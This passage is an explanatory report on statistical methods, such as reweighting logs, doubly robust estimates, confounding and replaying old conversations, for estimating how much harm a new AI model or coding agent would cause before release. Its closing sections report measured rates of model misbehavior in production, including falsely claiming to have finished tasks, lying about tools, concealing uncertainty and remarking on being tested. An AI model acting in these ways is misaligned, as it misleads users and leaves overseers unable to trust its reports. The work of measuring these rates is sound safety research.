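A reweighted log of 10,000 cases gives the company less information than 10,000 cases of the candidate's own use would, because a tenth of the logged cases carry 80 percent of the weight. Analysts often measure this loss of information by the effective sample size, which *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) defines as the number of cases times the square of the mean weight, divided by the mean of the squared weights. It equals the number of cases when all weights are equal and falls toward 1 when one weight dominates. For the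 coding agent, the mean weight is 1 and the mean of the squared weights is 6.44, so the effective sample size is about 1,550.

This is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, found that its derivation needs so many assumptions that they hesitate to call the formula even a reasonable approximation. The formula also ignores which cases end in harm, and in the example nearly all the harms follow direct actions, which have the largest weights. The estimate of 1.62 percent has a standard error of 0.36 percentage points, and a trial of the candidate would need about 1,250 cases to be as precise. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.3 percent, so the company can be confident that the candidate does more harm than the old system, but not about how much more.

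### Adding a model of harm

The analyst can also train a statistical model to predict the chance of harm from the context and the action. The direct method averages this model's predictions for the actions the candidate would take, without using weights. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, explain that this often gives inaccurate estimates because analysts fit the model without regard to the candidate, so it may be accurate mainly in situations that hardly matter for evaluating it.

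The doubly robust estimate starts from the same predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them. If q(x, a) is the predicted chance of harm, and q(x, π₁) is its average over the candidate's actions in context x, then

estimate = (1/n) Σ [ q(xᵢ, π₁) + wᵢ (yᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

If the predictions are right, the corrections average out to zero, whatever the weights. If the predictions are wrong but the weights are right, the corrections remove the error on average. The next table shows the coding agent's estimate when the analyst gets the predictions, the weights, or both wrong.

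| Mistake | Direct method | Weights only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62% | 1.62% | 1.62% |
| Model predicts 1% harm from direct actions instead of 2% | 0.82% | 1.62% | 1.62% |
| Analyst thinks the old system acted directly 12.5% of the time instead of 10% | 1.62% | 1.30% | 1.62% |
| Both | 0.82% | 1.30% | 1.46% |

When the model and the probability are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is also wrong, but by less than the other estimates. Dudík and colleagues proved that its bias is the average of the product of the two errors. Here the model's estimate for direct actions is 1 percentage point too low, the relative error in the probability is 0.2, and the candidate acts directly 80 percent of the time, so the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.16 percentage points.

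The researchers also tested the methods on nine public classification datasets. They hid all but one randomly chosen answer for each item, so they knew both the true error rate of a classifier and the probability of seeing each answer. Over 500 repetitions, the weighted and doubly robust estimates were unbiased, while the direct method had a much larger bias. The doubly robust estimate varied less than the weighted one.

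The gain in precision may be small when harms are rare. In the coding example, a model that correctly predicts 2 percent harm from direct actions reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 2 percent, because most of the uncertainty comes from which few cases go wrong. The method helps more if the model can predict which cases are dangerous, but it still requires overlap and a log that contains the reasons for each choice.

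### Sessions with many steps

An agent usually makes many decisions in a session, and one early decision can change everything that follows. The weight of a session is therefore the product of the weights of its steps. If the agent acts directly ten times in a row, the weight is 8 to the tenth power, or about a billion.

The log contains almost no sessions like the candidate's. The candidate would act directly at least seven times in 88 percent of ten-step sessions, while the old system would do so in about one in 110,000. A log of 10,000 sessions therefore probably contains none. In theory, it takes more than 120 million logged sessions to provide as much information as one session with the candidate, so the log's effective sample size is close to zero.

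*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from a standard simulated task in which a car has to get up a hill. A single 20-step run could in principle have contributed a value of about 2.5 billion to the average, but the largest value in 100,000 runs was about 316. An estimate of this kind is correct on average only because a very rare log would produce an enormous overestimate. Most logs produce an estimate that is too low, so if the estimate is of harm, they make the new system look safer than it is.

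Analysts can reduce the variance by clipping the weights, for example by replacing any weight above 50 with 50, but Taufiq notes that this introduces bias. In the coding example, clipping would lower the estimated harm further, because it shrinks the weights of the sessions that resemble the candidate's. Taufiq's method weights cases by how the distribution of outcomes changes rather than how the policy changes. In 2015, Jiang and Li adapted doubly robust estimation to decisions with many steps. Thomas and Brunskill extended that estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, the mean squared error was often orders of magnitude smaller than with existing methods.

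A developer can also make reweighting easier by changing less of the system. A step's weight is 1 wherever the old and new policies assign the same probabilities to actions. If the new system differs from the old one only in whether it asks before the first deletion in a session, only that step affects the session's weight, and a ten-step session is no harder to reweight than a single decision.

### When the old system never did it

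Suppose that 5 percent of the logged commands would have changed a live database. The old agent always asked before running these, but the candidate would always run them directly. The estimated harm rate for the other 95 percent of commands is still 1.62 percent. The log contains no direct actions on live databases, so the candidate's harm rate there could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Its overall harm rate is therefore between 1.54 and 6.54 percent, apart from sampling error. A log ten times as large would not narrow this range.

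The problem is easy to miss because the formulas still produce a number. Every logged case with a live database gets a weight of zero, because the candidate would never ask there. The plain estimate is 1.54 percent, which treats all the missing cases as harmless, and the self-normalized estimate is 1.62 percent, which treats them as similar to the rest. Thomas and colleagues prove that missing overlap can only make the plain estimate too low. This is safe for their purposes, because they measure rewards and want to avoid overstating them, but it is dangerous when counting harms. The analyst can fix this by giving each session a reward of 1 if no harm followed and 0 otherwise. The missing cases then count as failures, and the plain estimate corresponds to the worst-case harm rate of 6.54 percent.

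Narrower bounds require an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a method that uses such an assumption and applies it to a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding whether to release people before trial. One part of the assessment flags people at elevated risk of violent crime. It adds up points for factors such as earlier violent convictions and raises the flag at 4 points or more. Because the rule is deterministic, the log contains no cases in which someone with 3 points was flagged or someone with 5 points was not.

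The researchers had 1,891 cases from an experiment that randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, but not what the assessment recommended. They could use these cases to estimate the effect of showing the assessment at each point total. To predict results under a different threshold, they assumed the effect could change only by a limited amount from one point total to the next. They then computed every result consistent with the data and that assumption, and chose the threshold whose worst possible result, compared with the current rule, was best. If no change is sure to help, this procedure keeps the current rule.

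The method supported raising the threshold from 4 to 6, which would flag 95 percent fewer people, as long as a violent crime was counted as no more than seven times as bad as a flag. This held even when Ben-Michael and colleagues allowed the effect to change ten times as fast as it appeared to in the data. When violent crime was given more weight, the recommended threshold depended on the allowed rate of change, and at high enough weights the method returned to the old threshold. For the scores that predict missed court dates and new crimes in general, the data supported no change. Those scores have six levels, and the records contain too few alternatives for a given person to extrapolate from. The researchers caution that a lack of strong evidence for changing a rule does not show that the rule is good.

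A developer could treat a gate on risky commands the same way. Suppose the old gate refused everything with a risk score above 0.90 and the candidate gate would allow scores up to 0.94. If commands scored just below 0.90 do harm 3 percent of the time, and the developer assumes that harm rises by at most 1 percentage point for each 0.01 of score, the newly allowed commands do harm at most 7 percent of the time. The log cannot confirm this assumption, because the old gate refused every command in that range. Risk scores for commands may also behave less smoothly than points for past convictions, since a single character can decide whether a command deletes one file or all of them.

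### Releasing only if a bound is good enough

An estimate may look acceptable by luck, so Thomas and colleagues propose a stricter test. The company sets a minimum standard and releases the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its performance exceeds that standard. With a 95 percent confidence bound, a candidate that falls short of the standard should pass the test at most 5 percent of the time.

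For a count of harms, the company needs the upper bound on the estimate to be below a maximum. Suppose the coding agent's maximum is 2 percent. The estimate of 1.62 percent is low enough, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 2.2 percent if the analyst treats the estimate's error as normally distributed. A more cautious bound, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, is 3.3 percent, so the candidate fails with either bound. If the harm rates stayed the same, the company would need about 24,000 logged cases to pass with the first bound and nearly 100,000 with the second.

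Cautious bounds become useless when a few weights could be enormous. In the car example, the average result was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard lower bounds from 100,000 runs included −129,703 and −5,831,000. Thomas and colleagues get a better bound by capping every value at a threshold, chosen using a separate twentieth of the data. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. Their bound for the same runs was 0.154.

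They also tried the method on online advertising, using a simulator they built from a large company's website data. Visitors clicked at about 0.4 percent of steps, so clicks were about as rare as harms in the coding example. The new policy was 12 percent better than the old one, but the method needed 2 million simulated visitor histories of 20 steps each to show with 95 percent confidence that the new policy was better at all. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so the company could have collected that many histories in days or weeks, but a developer whose agent handles a few thousand sessions a day could not collect them that quickly.

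*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) states the guarantee's assumptions. The future must resemble the past, including the kinds of users who arrive and how they respond. The analyst must know the logging policy's probabilities, and the sessions must be independent of each other, which they may not be if a few heavy users produce most of them. Tighter bounds based on a normal approximation or on resampling the data also make an assumption that is usually false but often close enough to true, so the paper calls algorithms that use them "semi-safe". All of these bounds are on average performance, which can be good even if the candidate does badly for one group of users.

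The data for the test must also be separate from the data used to choose the candidate. If a team tests ten candidates on one log, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can be as high as 50 percent. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids the split by choosing candidates in a way that depends very little on any single record, an idea from data privacy research. The method can check several outcomes at once, such as whether a policy for sending text messages keeps more users without raising costs too far. On real text-message data, it found acceptable policies up to four times as often as other methods. It requires that the old system's probability of choosing each action be known and above some minimum in every context.

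### When the action is a piece of text

So far the agent has had two options, to act or to ask. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the reply's importance weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If a candidate were 5 percent more likely than the old model to choose each token in a 200-token reply, the reply's weight would be about 17,000. Outside evaluators usually can't compute these weights, because companies often don't reveal their models' token probabilities.

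One way around this is to evaluate only a few simple choices the system makes before it writes. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with a chatbot that analyzed people's fitness data. They looked only at which tool the chatbot used, if any, and whether its reply was concise or detailed. The log did not contain the probabilities of these choices, so they estimated them with a statistical model. They clipped weights at 50, and used self-normalized estimates for tool success and doubly robust estimates for users' ratings.

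On their combined score, always using a tool did best, at 0.304 (95 percent interval 0.001 to 0.524), against 0.044 for never using one (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the score is put together, because never using tools scored higher on tool success and engagement alone. The estimates also differed sharply between kinds of user. Constant tool use appeared to harm people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, by both measures. However, the study had seven users, in four groups, and 280 rated replies, so a group's result may reflect one or two people. Ozolcer and Bae present the findings as a pilot and do not claim to estimate a policy's effect over a whole conversation.

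Another approach compares replies by meaning. Two replies can give the same advice in different words, so two models' replies may overlap much more in meaning than in exact wording. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) starts with human ratings of an old model's replies and a set of unrated replies from the new model. A grader model scores both sets. The estimate is the average grade of the new replies, plus a correction for the grader's errors on the old ones. To make the correction fit the new model, *OTROPE* converts every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives more weight to old replies that are close to new ones. It finds the weights with optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

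In a simulated test with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated examples, ordinary importance weights were nearly all close to zero when the two models differed strongly, so the doubly robust correction almost vanished. The new method had the smallest error, and Xiang and colleagues report that it also outperformed the alternatives on real evaluation tasks. It needs new replies from the candidate, and it estimates how people would rate those replies, which may differ from the replies' effects. Replies with similar meanings also may not be similarly harmful. For example, the method may treat a command that deletes a test folder as almost identical to one that deletes the folder next to it.

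For agents that act over many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator trained on the log. The simulator generates what the agent would see next, such as a web page, the candidate agent responds, and the two alternate until the task ends. Another part of the model predicts the reward, and averaging it over many simulated sessions gives the estimate. The simulator generates each page as a whole instead of one token at a time so that an early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the page, but errors can still build up from page to page.

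Liu and colleagues report that the method ranked agents correctly on several kinds of task and outperformed older off-policy evaluation methods. A correct ranking may be enough to choose the more capable of two agents, but not to make a release decision that depends on whether the harm rate is 0.3 or 3 percent. The method also keeps simulated sessions close to those in the log, partly because the logging policy is unknown. If no logged agent deleted a live database, the simulator has no data on what happens after such a deletion.

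### Planning the log in advance

Many of these difficulties arise because nobody designed the logs for this purpose. A company that expects to evaluate successors can have its current system choose actions partly at random and record the probabilities. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows which probabilities give the most accurate estimate. If the company knows nothing about future candidates or about how good the actions are, the system should choose all actions equally often. If the company knows both, the system should choose each action in proportion to the candidate's probability of choosing it times the square root of the action's success rate.

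The way a log is collected can greatly change how much data an accurate estimate needs. In one simulation, a system chose among 10,000 items to recommend, and the candidate system would recommend only the ten best. A log of 1,000 recommendations that concentrated on the ten items with the highest predicted success gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 recommendations chosen uniformly. Users also got better recommendations during data collection.

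When the outcome is harm, the last advantage becomes a drawback. By the same formula, the best way to learn the coding candidate's harm rate is to act directly about 95 percent of the time, which is riskier than the candidate itself. The next table shows how much harm to expect from 10,000 cases at different settings, and how much we would learn from them.

| How often the logging system acts directly | Expected harms in 10,000 cases | Standard error of the candidate's estimated harm rate |
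|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.36 points |
| 30% | 67 | 0.21 points |
| 50% | 105 | 0.16 points |
| 80% (same as the candidate) | 162 | 0.13 points |
| 95% | about 190 | 0.12 points |

Raising the randomized share from 10 to 30 percent removes about two fifths of the error but causes 38 more harms. Above 30 percent, each further reduction in error causes more additional harms. A company could reduce these harms by randomizing only where users can easily undo a mistake, but the log would then contain no evidence about the cases where they can't.

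### Density ratios in trial emulation

Epidemiologists also multiply weights when they estimate the effect of staying on a treatment. In the emulated trial of autonomous mode, an account that keeps the mode on for 30 days has a weight of about 5 if its chance of keeping it on each day was 95 percent, and about 800 if that chance was 80 percent. A few accounts with weights near 800 can determine the result.

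Ke, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios*, borrow a solution from off-policy evaluation. They weight each patient by current condition alone, rather than by multiplying the probabilities of everything that happened to the patient. They first simulate which patients would still be free of the disease at each point if everyone followed the treatment. Then they train a classifier to tell these simulated patients from the real ones who kept to it. If a real patient's condition is three times as common among the simulated patients as among the real ones, the patient gets a weight of 3. This ratio is called a density ratio.

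The method performed well in Ke and colleagues' simulations, including some with poor adherence and rare outcomes. It avoids the long product of probabilities, but it requires that a patient's current condition contain everything in the history that matters for future risk, and that the models simulating the patients be right. It still requires overlap, which can fail when a condition that would be common under the treatment does not occur among the patients who kept to it.

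## What if the log leaves out why a case went to one system and not another?

Reweighting can correct only for differences that appear in the log. Doctors choose a drug partly based on how ill a patient is, which also affects the outcome. A drug reserved for the sickest patients can therefore look harmful even when it helps. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where "indication" means the reason for the prescription.

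*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives several examples of drugs that can appear to cause harm because of which patients get them. COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers, can appear to cause stomach or bowel bleeding because patients with risk factors for it are more likely to get them. Insulin can appear to cause heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. This problem is called confounding by indication. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* reviewed 117 articles about bias in health databases and found that 38 mentioned it, more than any other specific kind of confounding.

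### How AI systems come to do different work

Users often choose the model themselves. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) found that paying users chose Opus, then the company's most capable class of models, for 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 percent of educational ones. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that the type of work pays. If mistakes also do more damage in better-paid work, Opus will look more harmful than it is.

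A model that is popular with experienced users could also get credit for their skill. In the same data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was 3 points within the same kind of task, and 4 points after further adjustment for the model, the type of use and the country. Anthropic acknowledges that early users may differ from later ones in other ways, and that people who got poor results may have left.

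In other cases the choice is made by a router, which is software that picks a model for each request. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that a larger model will look worse than it is if the router sends it the harder requests. Some routers deliberately separate requests by risk. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. That model would then have a disproportionate share of the users who come to harm.

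Anthropic's Fable models pass many risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back, so Opus also gets any harmless questions that follow. The automated checks read files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so a log that keeps only the message may not show why the switch happened.

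People also override some of a system's actions. Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 100 would do harm, and users stop 80 of the harmful ones and 120 of the harmless ones. The log then records 20 harms from 800 commands, or 2.5 percent. If the company let the agent run unattended, the rate would be 10 percent.

Finally, a developer may change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Suppose a company tells its agent in September to make a backup before deleting anything. If the new model did most of its work after that date and the old model before it, the benefit of the backups will look like a benefit of the new model. The analyst can correct for this if each log entry includes the prompt version.

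Changing a router also changes the mix of requests in a model's logs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology-related switches to Opus by about 85 percent in testing. Fable's logs from before and after the update therefore cover different mixes of requests, even though the model's name stayed the same.

### A more harmful model that looks safer

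In the following invented log, the new model does twice as much harm as the old one on both easy and hard tasks.

| Harmful tasks | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 8,000 (0.1%) | 1 of 2,000 (0.05%) |
| Hard | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 80 of 8,000 (1%) |
| All | 48 of 10,000 (0.48%) | 81 of 10,000 (0.81%) |

The new model has the lower total because it received mostly easy tasks. The analyst can remove this advantage by applying both models' rates to the same mix of tasks, which statisticians call standardization. With equal shares of easy and hard tasks, the new model's rate is 1.05 percent and the old model's is 0.525 percent. If 90 percent of tasks were easy, the rates would be 0.29 and 0.145 percent. The new model's rate is twice the old model's in both cases, but it would cause far fewer additional harms when most tasks are easy, so the company should use the mix it expects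 after release.

A real log may contain hundreds of relevant factors, and few tasks will match on all of them. Analysts therefore often combine the factors into a propensity score, which is the probability that a case with those recorded features goes to the new system. Among cases with the same score, the recorded factors are balanced on average between the two systems. The analyst can match such cases, or weight each case by one divided by the probability of the choice that was made. (This is the importance weight for a policy that sends every case to one system.)

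In the example, the score is 0.8 for easy tasks and 0.2 for hard ones, so each easy task that the new model handled counts 1.25 times and each hard one counts five times. The model's 48 harms become 210 in a weighted total of 20,000 tasks, which is again 1.05 percent.

This works because the log records difficulty perfectly. Suppose instead that the log has only a grader's guess of difficulty, which is right 80 percent of the time for both models' tasks. Adjusting for the guess gives a rate of 0.63 percent for the new model and 0.73 percent for the old one. The new model still looks safer, even though the guess is a fairly good measure of the confounder.

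Research on digoxin, a heart drug, shows a similar pattern. Ziff and colleagues reviewed 52 studies in 2015, and *Failure of current digoxin monitoring for toxicity* quotes their results.

| Type of evidence | Risk of death with digoxin, relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted comparisons | 1.76 |
| Adjusted comparisons | 1.61 |
| Studies matched on propensity scores | 1.18 |
| Randomized trials | 0.99 |

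Better adjustment removed more of the apparent harm, but even the matched studies had a confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.26, which excludes the trials' result. The rows come from different studies with different patients, so confounding may not explain the whole difference. *Reconsidering Digoxin in Atrial Fibrillation* attributes the reported deaths to confounding, but *Digoxin for atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a review of trials, finds the drug's effect on mortality unclear and lists longer follow-up as another possible reason for the excess deaths in observational studies.

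Choosing the right comparison can also help. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* recommends active-comparator designs, which compare a drug with another treatment for the same condition instead of with no treatment. An AI developer could likewise compare Fable with Opus only on requests that the safety checks did not flag. That would remove the largest known difference in risk, but users would still have their own reasons for choosing one or the other.

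### How much could an unrecorded factor change?

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero. If the analyst finds an effect anyway, something other than the choice of system must be producing it. For example, a coding log might show whether a project's tests were already failing when the session began, which neither model can have caused. Tests might be failing at the start of 10 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones. If 80 percent of the new model's tasks were easy, compared with 20 percent of the old model's, tests would be failing at the start of 16 percent of the new model's tasks and 34 percent of the old model's. The analyst could tell from this difference that the models received different work, even if the log didn't record difficulty. If there were no difference, the analyst could be a little more confident that the models received similar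 work, but a confounder unrelated to failing tests could still be present.

The E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced it in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes the inverse. If a new model appears to halve the risk, the RR of 0.5 becomes 2 and the E-value is 3.41. A hidden factor could account for the whole apparent benefit only if, after adjustment for the recorded factors, it was associated with either the choice of model or harm by a risk ratio of at least 3.41.

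In the example with easy and hard tasks, the apparent risk ratio is 0.59 and the E-value is 2.76. Hard tasks are four times as common among the old model's tasks as among the new model's, and 20 times as likely as easy tasks to end in harm. Both ratios exceed 2.76, so difficulty is strong enough to create the apparent benefit. An E-value of 3.41 may be less reassuring for a coding agent than for a drug, because a command on a live database can easily be 20 times as risky as one in a test folder.

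The marginal sensitivity model replaces a single estimate with a range. It starts from the odds that a case goes to the new system, given what the log records, and compares them with the odds for someone who also knew the hidden factor. The analyst assumes that the two differ by at most some factor Λ:

1/Λ ≤ (odds given the log and the hidden factor) / (odds given the log alone) ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. Larger values allow more explanations of the log, and the analyst calculates the best and worst results among them. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive the narrowest such range for a policy's performance.

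When harm is rare, the calculation is simple. Suppose the example log doesn't record difficulty. The new model caused harm in 0.48 percent of its own tasks. With Λ at 2, it might have caused harm in half to twice that share of the tasks that went to the old model, or 0.24 to 0.96 percent. Half of all tasks went to each model, so the new model's rate over all of them is between 0.36 and 0.72 percent.

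| Λ | New model's harm rate | Old model's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | 0.81% |
| 1.5 | 0.40–0.60% | 0.68–1.01% |
| 2 | 0.36–0.72% | 0.61–1.22% |
| 4 | 0.30–1.20% | 0.51–2.03% |

The ranges start to overlap when Λ is about 1.7, and above that you can no longer tell from the log which model is safer. The correct value here is 4, because the odds of going to the new model are 4 to 1 for easy tasks and 1 to 4 for hard ones. Only the last row's ranges contain both true rates, 1.05 and 0.525 percent.

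The analyst can't find the value of Λ in the log. If a coin had assigned every task and the new model really were safer, the log could contain the same counts of 48 and 81 harms, and Λ would be 1. A larger log would have the same problem. Parbhoo and colleagues suggest relying on experts' judgment of how much confounding there may be.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, suggest informing that judgment by leaving out each recorded factor in turn and seeing how much the odds of treatment change. They then assume that the hidden factor is about as influential as the recorded ones. That assumption may be reasonable for a thorough medical record, but it is riskier for a coding log that records the programming language and omits whether real customers depend on the project.

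The choice of Λ can change decisions. Jin and colleagues reanalyzed an American job training program that assigned eligibility at random, and used that randomization to help choose Λ. The standard method recommended training nearly everyone. As they allowed for more hidden confounding, their method became more restrictive, increasingly favoring people with more education but low earlier earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool program, the standard method recommended enrolling no children, while theirs recommended enrolling some, with priority for children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

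### When software makes the choice

AI developers have a large advantage over epidemiologists when a router assigns requests at random and records the probabilities. They then know the true propensity scores, which nobody knows for a doctor's prescriptions. The user's skill may still affect the outcome, but it can't have affected which system got the request except through information the router used.

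Language models also add randomness, because they usually pick each word partly by chance. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) argue in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that ordinary use therefore produces "micro experiments", each with one participant. To use these experiments, a developer needs to log a second reply the system could have given and how likely it was relative to the reply the user received.

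Suppose users ask a coding agent to delete files 10,000 times on live systems and 10,000 times on scratch projects. The agent makes a backup first in 90 percent of its replies on live systems and 10 percent on scratch projects. A backup halves the risk, from 4 to 2 percent on live systems and from 0.2 to 0.1 percent on scratch projects. For each request, the software generates two replies and uses one at random.

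| Harm rate | Backup first | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1.81% | 0.58% |
| Requests where only one of the two replies included a backup | 1.05% | 2.10% |

In the first row, backups appear to triple the harm because the agent makes them mostly where the danger is greatest. The second row gives the correct ratio because, among requests where the replies differed, chance alone decided whether the agent made a backup. Both columns therefore contain the same mix of live and scratch projects, and the log doesn't need to record which were which. In a mathematical example, Athey and colleagues show that this estimate stays correct when an unrecorded trait affects both what people see and how they respond, while ordinary adjustment grows more biased.

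The developer can generate the second reply later with another call to the model, but must use the same model version, prompt and randomness setting. Athey and colleagues also describe a check. Among requests where 30 percent of the regenerated replies include a backup, about 30 percent of the original replies should also include one.

The unused reply can also serve as a negative control, since it can't have affected the user. If its features still help predict harm after the analyst accounts for the reply the user received, the requests must differ in some other way. In the paper's example, adjusting for a recorded preference removed the unused reply's false effect only when that preference was the effect's only cause.

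The method estimates the effect of a feature as the system currently produces it, so if replies with backups also tend to contain more warnings, the estimate includes the effect of the warnings. The method also gives no information about requests where the agent always does the same thing, and very little about an action the agent takes once in a million runs. The result could support an instruction to make more backups, but it doesn't estimate how much harm a new model would do.

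### What chance did not decide

The model's randomness affects how it answers a request, but not who makes the request. Anthropic notes that users bring its models tasks they are more confident will work. The result of a micro experiment on those tasks may hold for current users but not for people who would arrive after a wider release, because they would have different projects and know less about what the agent can do.

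When a person picks Opus from a menu, there is no probability to log. A router's records may not help either. If a safety check sends every flagged request to Opus, the company knows the probability of that assignment (the propensity score) is exactly 1, but it can't compare the two models on flagged requests because the other model answered none of them. Frauen and colleagues say it is an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for a router's choices. Athey and colleagues propose a deliberate experiment in which two models answer each request and the user rates one of the answers, chosen at random.

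People also decide what to do after the model replies. Suppose chance determines whether the agent explains a command before asking for approval. Sessions with and without explanations are then comparable, but the commands that users approved in each group may not be. If explanations lead users to approve some unfamiliar commands they would otherwise reject, the approved commands may be riskier in the sessions with explanations, even though the agent proposed the same commands in both groups. Athey and colleagues derive the same error in a mathematical example in which people see randomly assigned appeals to fund a loan, and comparing only the appeals that succeed gives a biased result.

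An analyst can avoid this error by counting the harm in all sessions, including those where the user refused the command. That count measures the effect of giving explanations, but not how much the user's approval protects against harm. Users tend to intervene when something looks wrong, so the commands they stop differ from those they let through. Measuring the protection requires randomizing the review itself, as Sawarni and colleagues did with their simulated shop.

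## Can old conversations be replayed through a new model?

If a log doesn't show what a candidate model would do, the developer can put the candidate into the logged situations and see how it behaves. Williams and colleagues tested this method, called deployment simulation, on four of OpenAI's releases. Three of these researchers had already tried to predict misbehavior from recent user conversations in a December 2025 post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The later work uses a slightly refined version of that post's categories of misaligned behavior.

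### From a stored conversation to a forecast

To replay old conversations through a new model, the developer first draws user messages at random from recent conversations. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest. The part it keeps is called a prefix. The candidate model then writes the next reply in a setting that imitates the real product as closely as possible.

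In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. The developer adds any new kinds to the list and settles on a grader for each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind. If the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

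Suppose the graders flag 20 of 200,000 simulated replies for harassment, or 10 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 15 per 100,000, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Some of that difference could be chance, since a count of 20 has a standard error of about 4.5. The developer can make this comparison because the forecast is a rate in ordinary use. A score on deliberately difficult prompts is much harder to check after release because it doesn't estimate that rate.

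### Replay compared with reweighting

Replaying old conversations through the candidate model needs no importance weights, because the candidate writes its own replies. Each reply counts equally, so 200,000 replies have an effective sample size of 200,000.

Replay also needs much less overlap between the two models' behavior than reweighting does. The log must contain the situations that the candidate will meet, but the old model need not have acted as the candidate would. If the old agent always asked before changing a live database and the candidate never would, reweighting gives no information about changes made without asking, but replay would show the candidate making them.

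Replaying old conversations through a new model wouldn't show how often its replies lead to harm, because nobody received those replies and a grader has to judge them. In this respect replay resembles the direct method, but with a grader instead of a statistical model of harm. If the grader is wrong, there are no recorded outcomes to correct it.

### Three changes of model

Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine mostly covered misaligned behavior, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, did the grading.

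They first compared the simulation with the difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. These are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and they cover nine categories of disallowed content. Over three changes of model, that gives 27 predictions of whether a category would become more or less common. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

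Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time, while the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000. Such tests can't detect a change once every model passes, which is a real weakness. But without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 correct predictions out of 10, against 7 out of 10 for the difficult prompts.

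The simulation's forecasts also correlated strongly with the rates after release, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, and any forecast that gets the common and rare categories roughly right will correlate well. GPT-5.4, for example, concealed its uncertainty more than 100 times as often as it remarked on being tested. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

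### The forecast that nothing will change

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, the researchers registered their main hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple forecast. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did not beat the simple forecast overall because its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two forecasts were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three.

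The next table shows two of its better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of its worse ones.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
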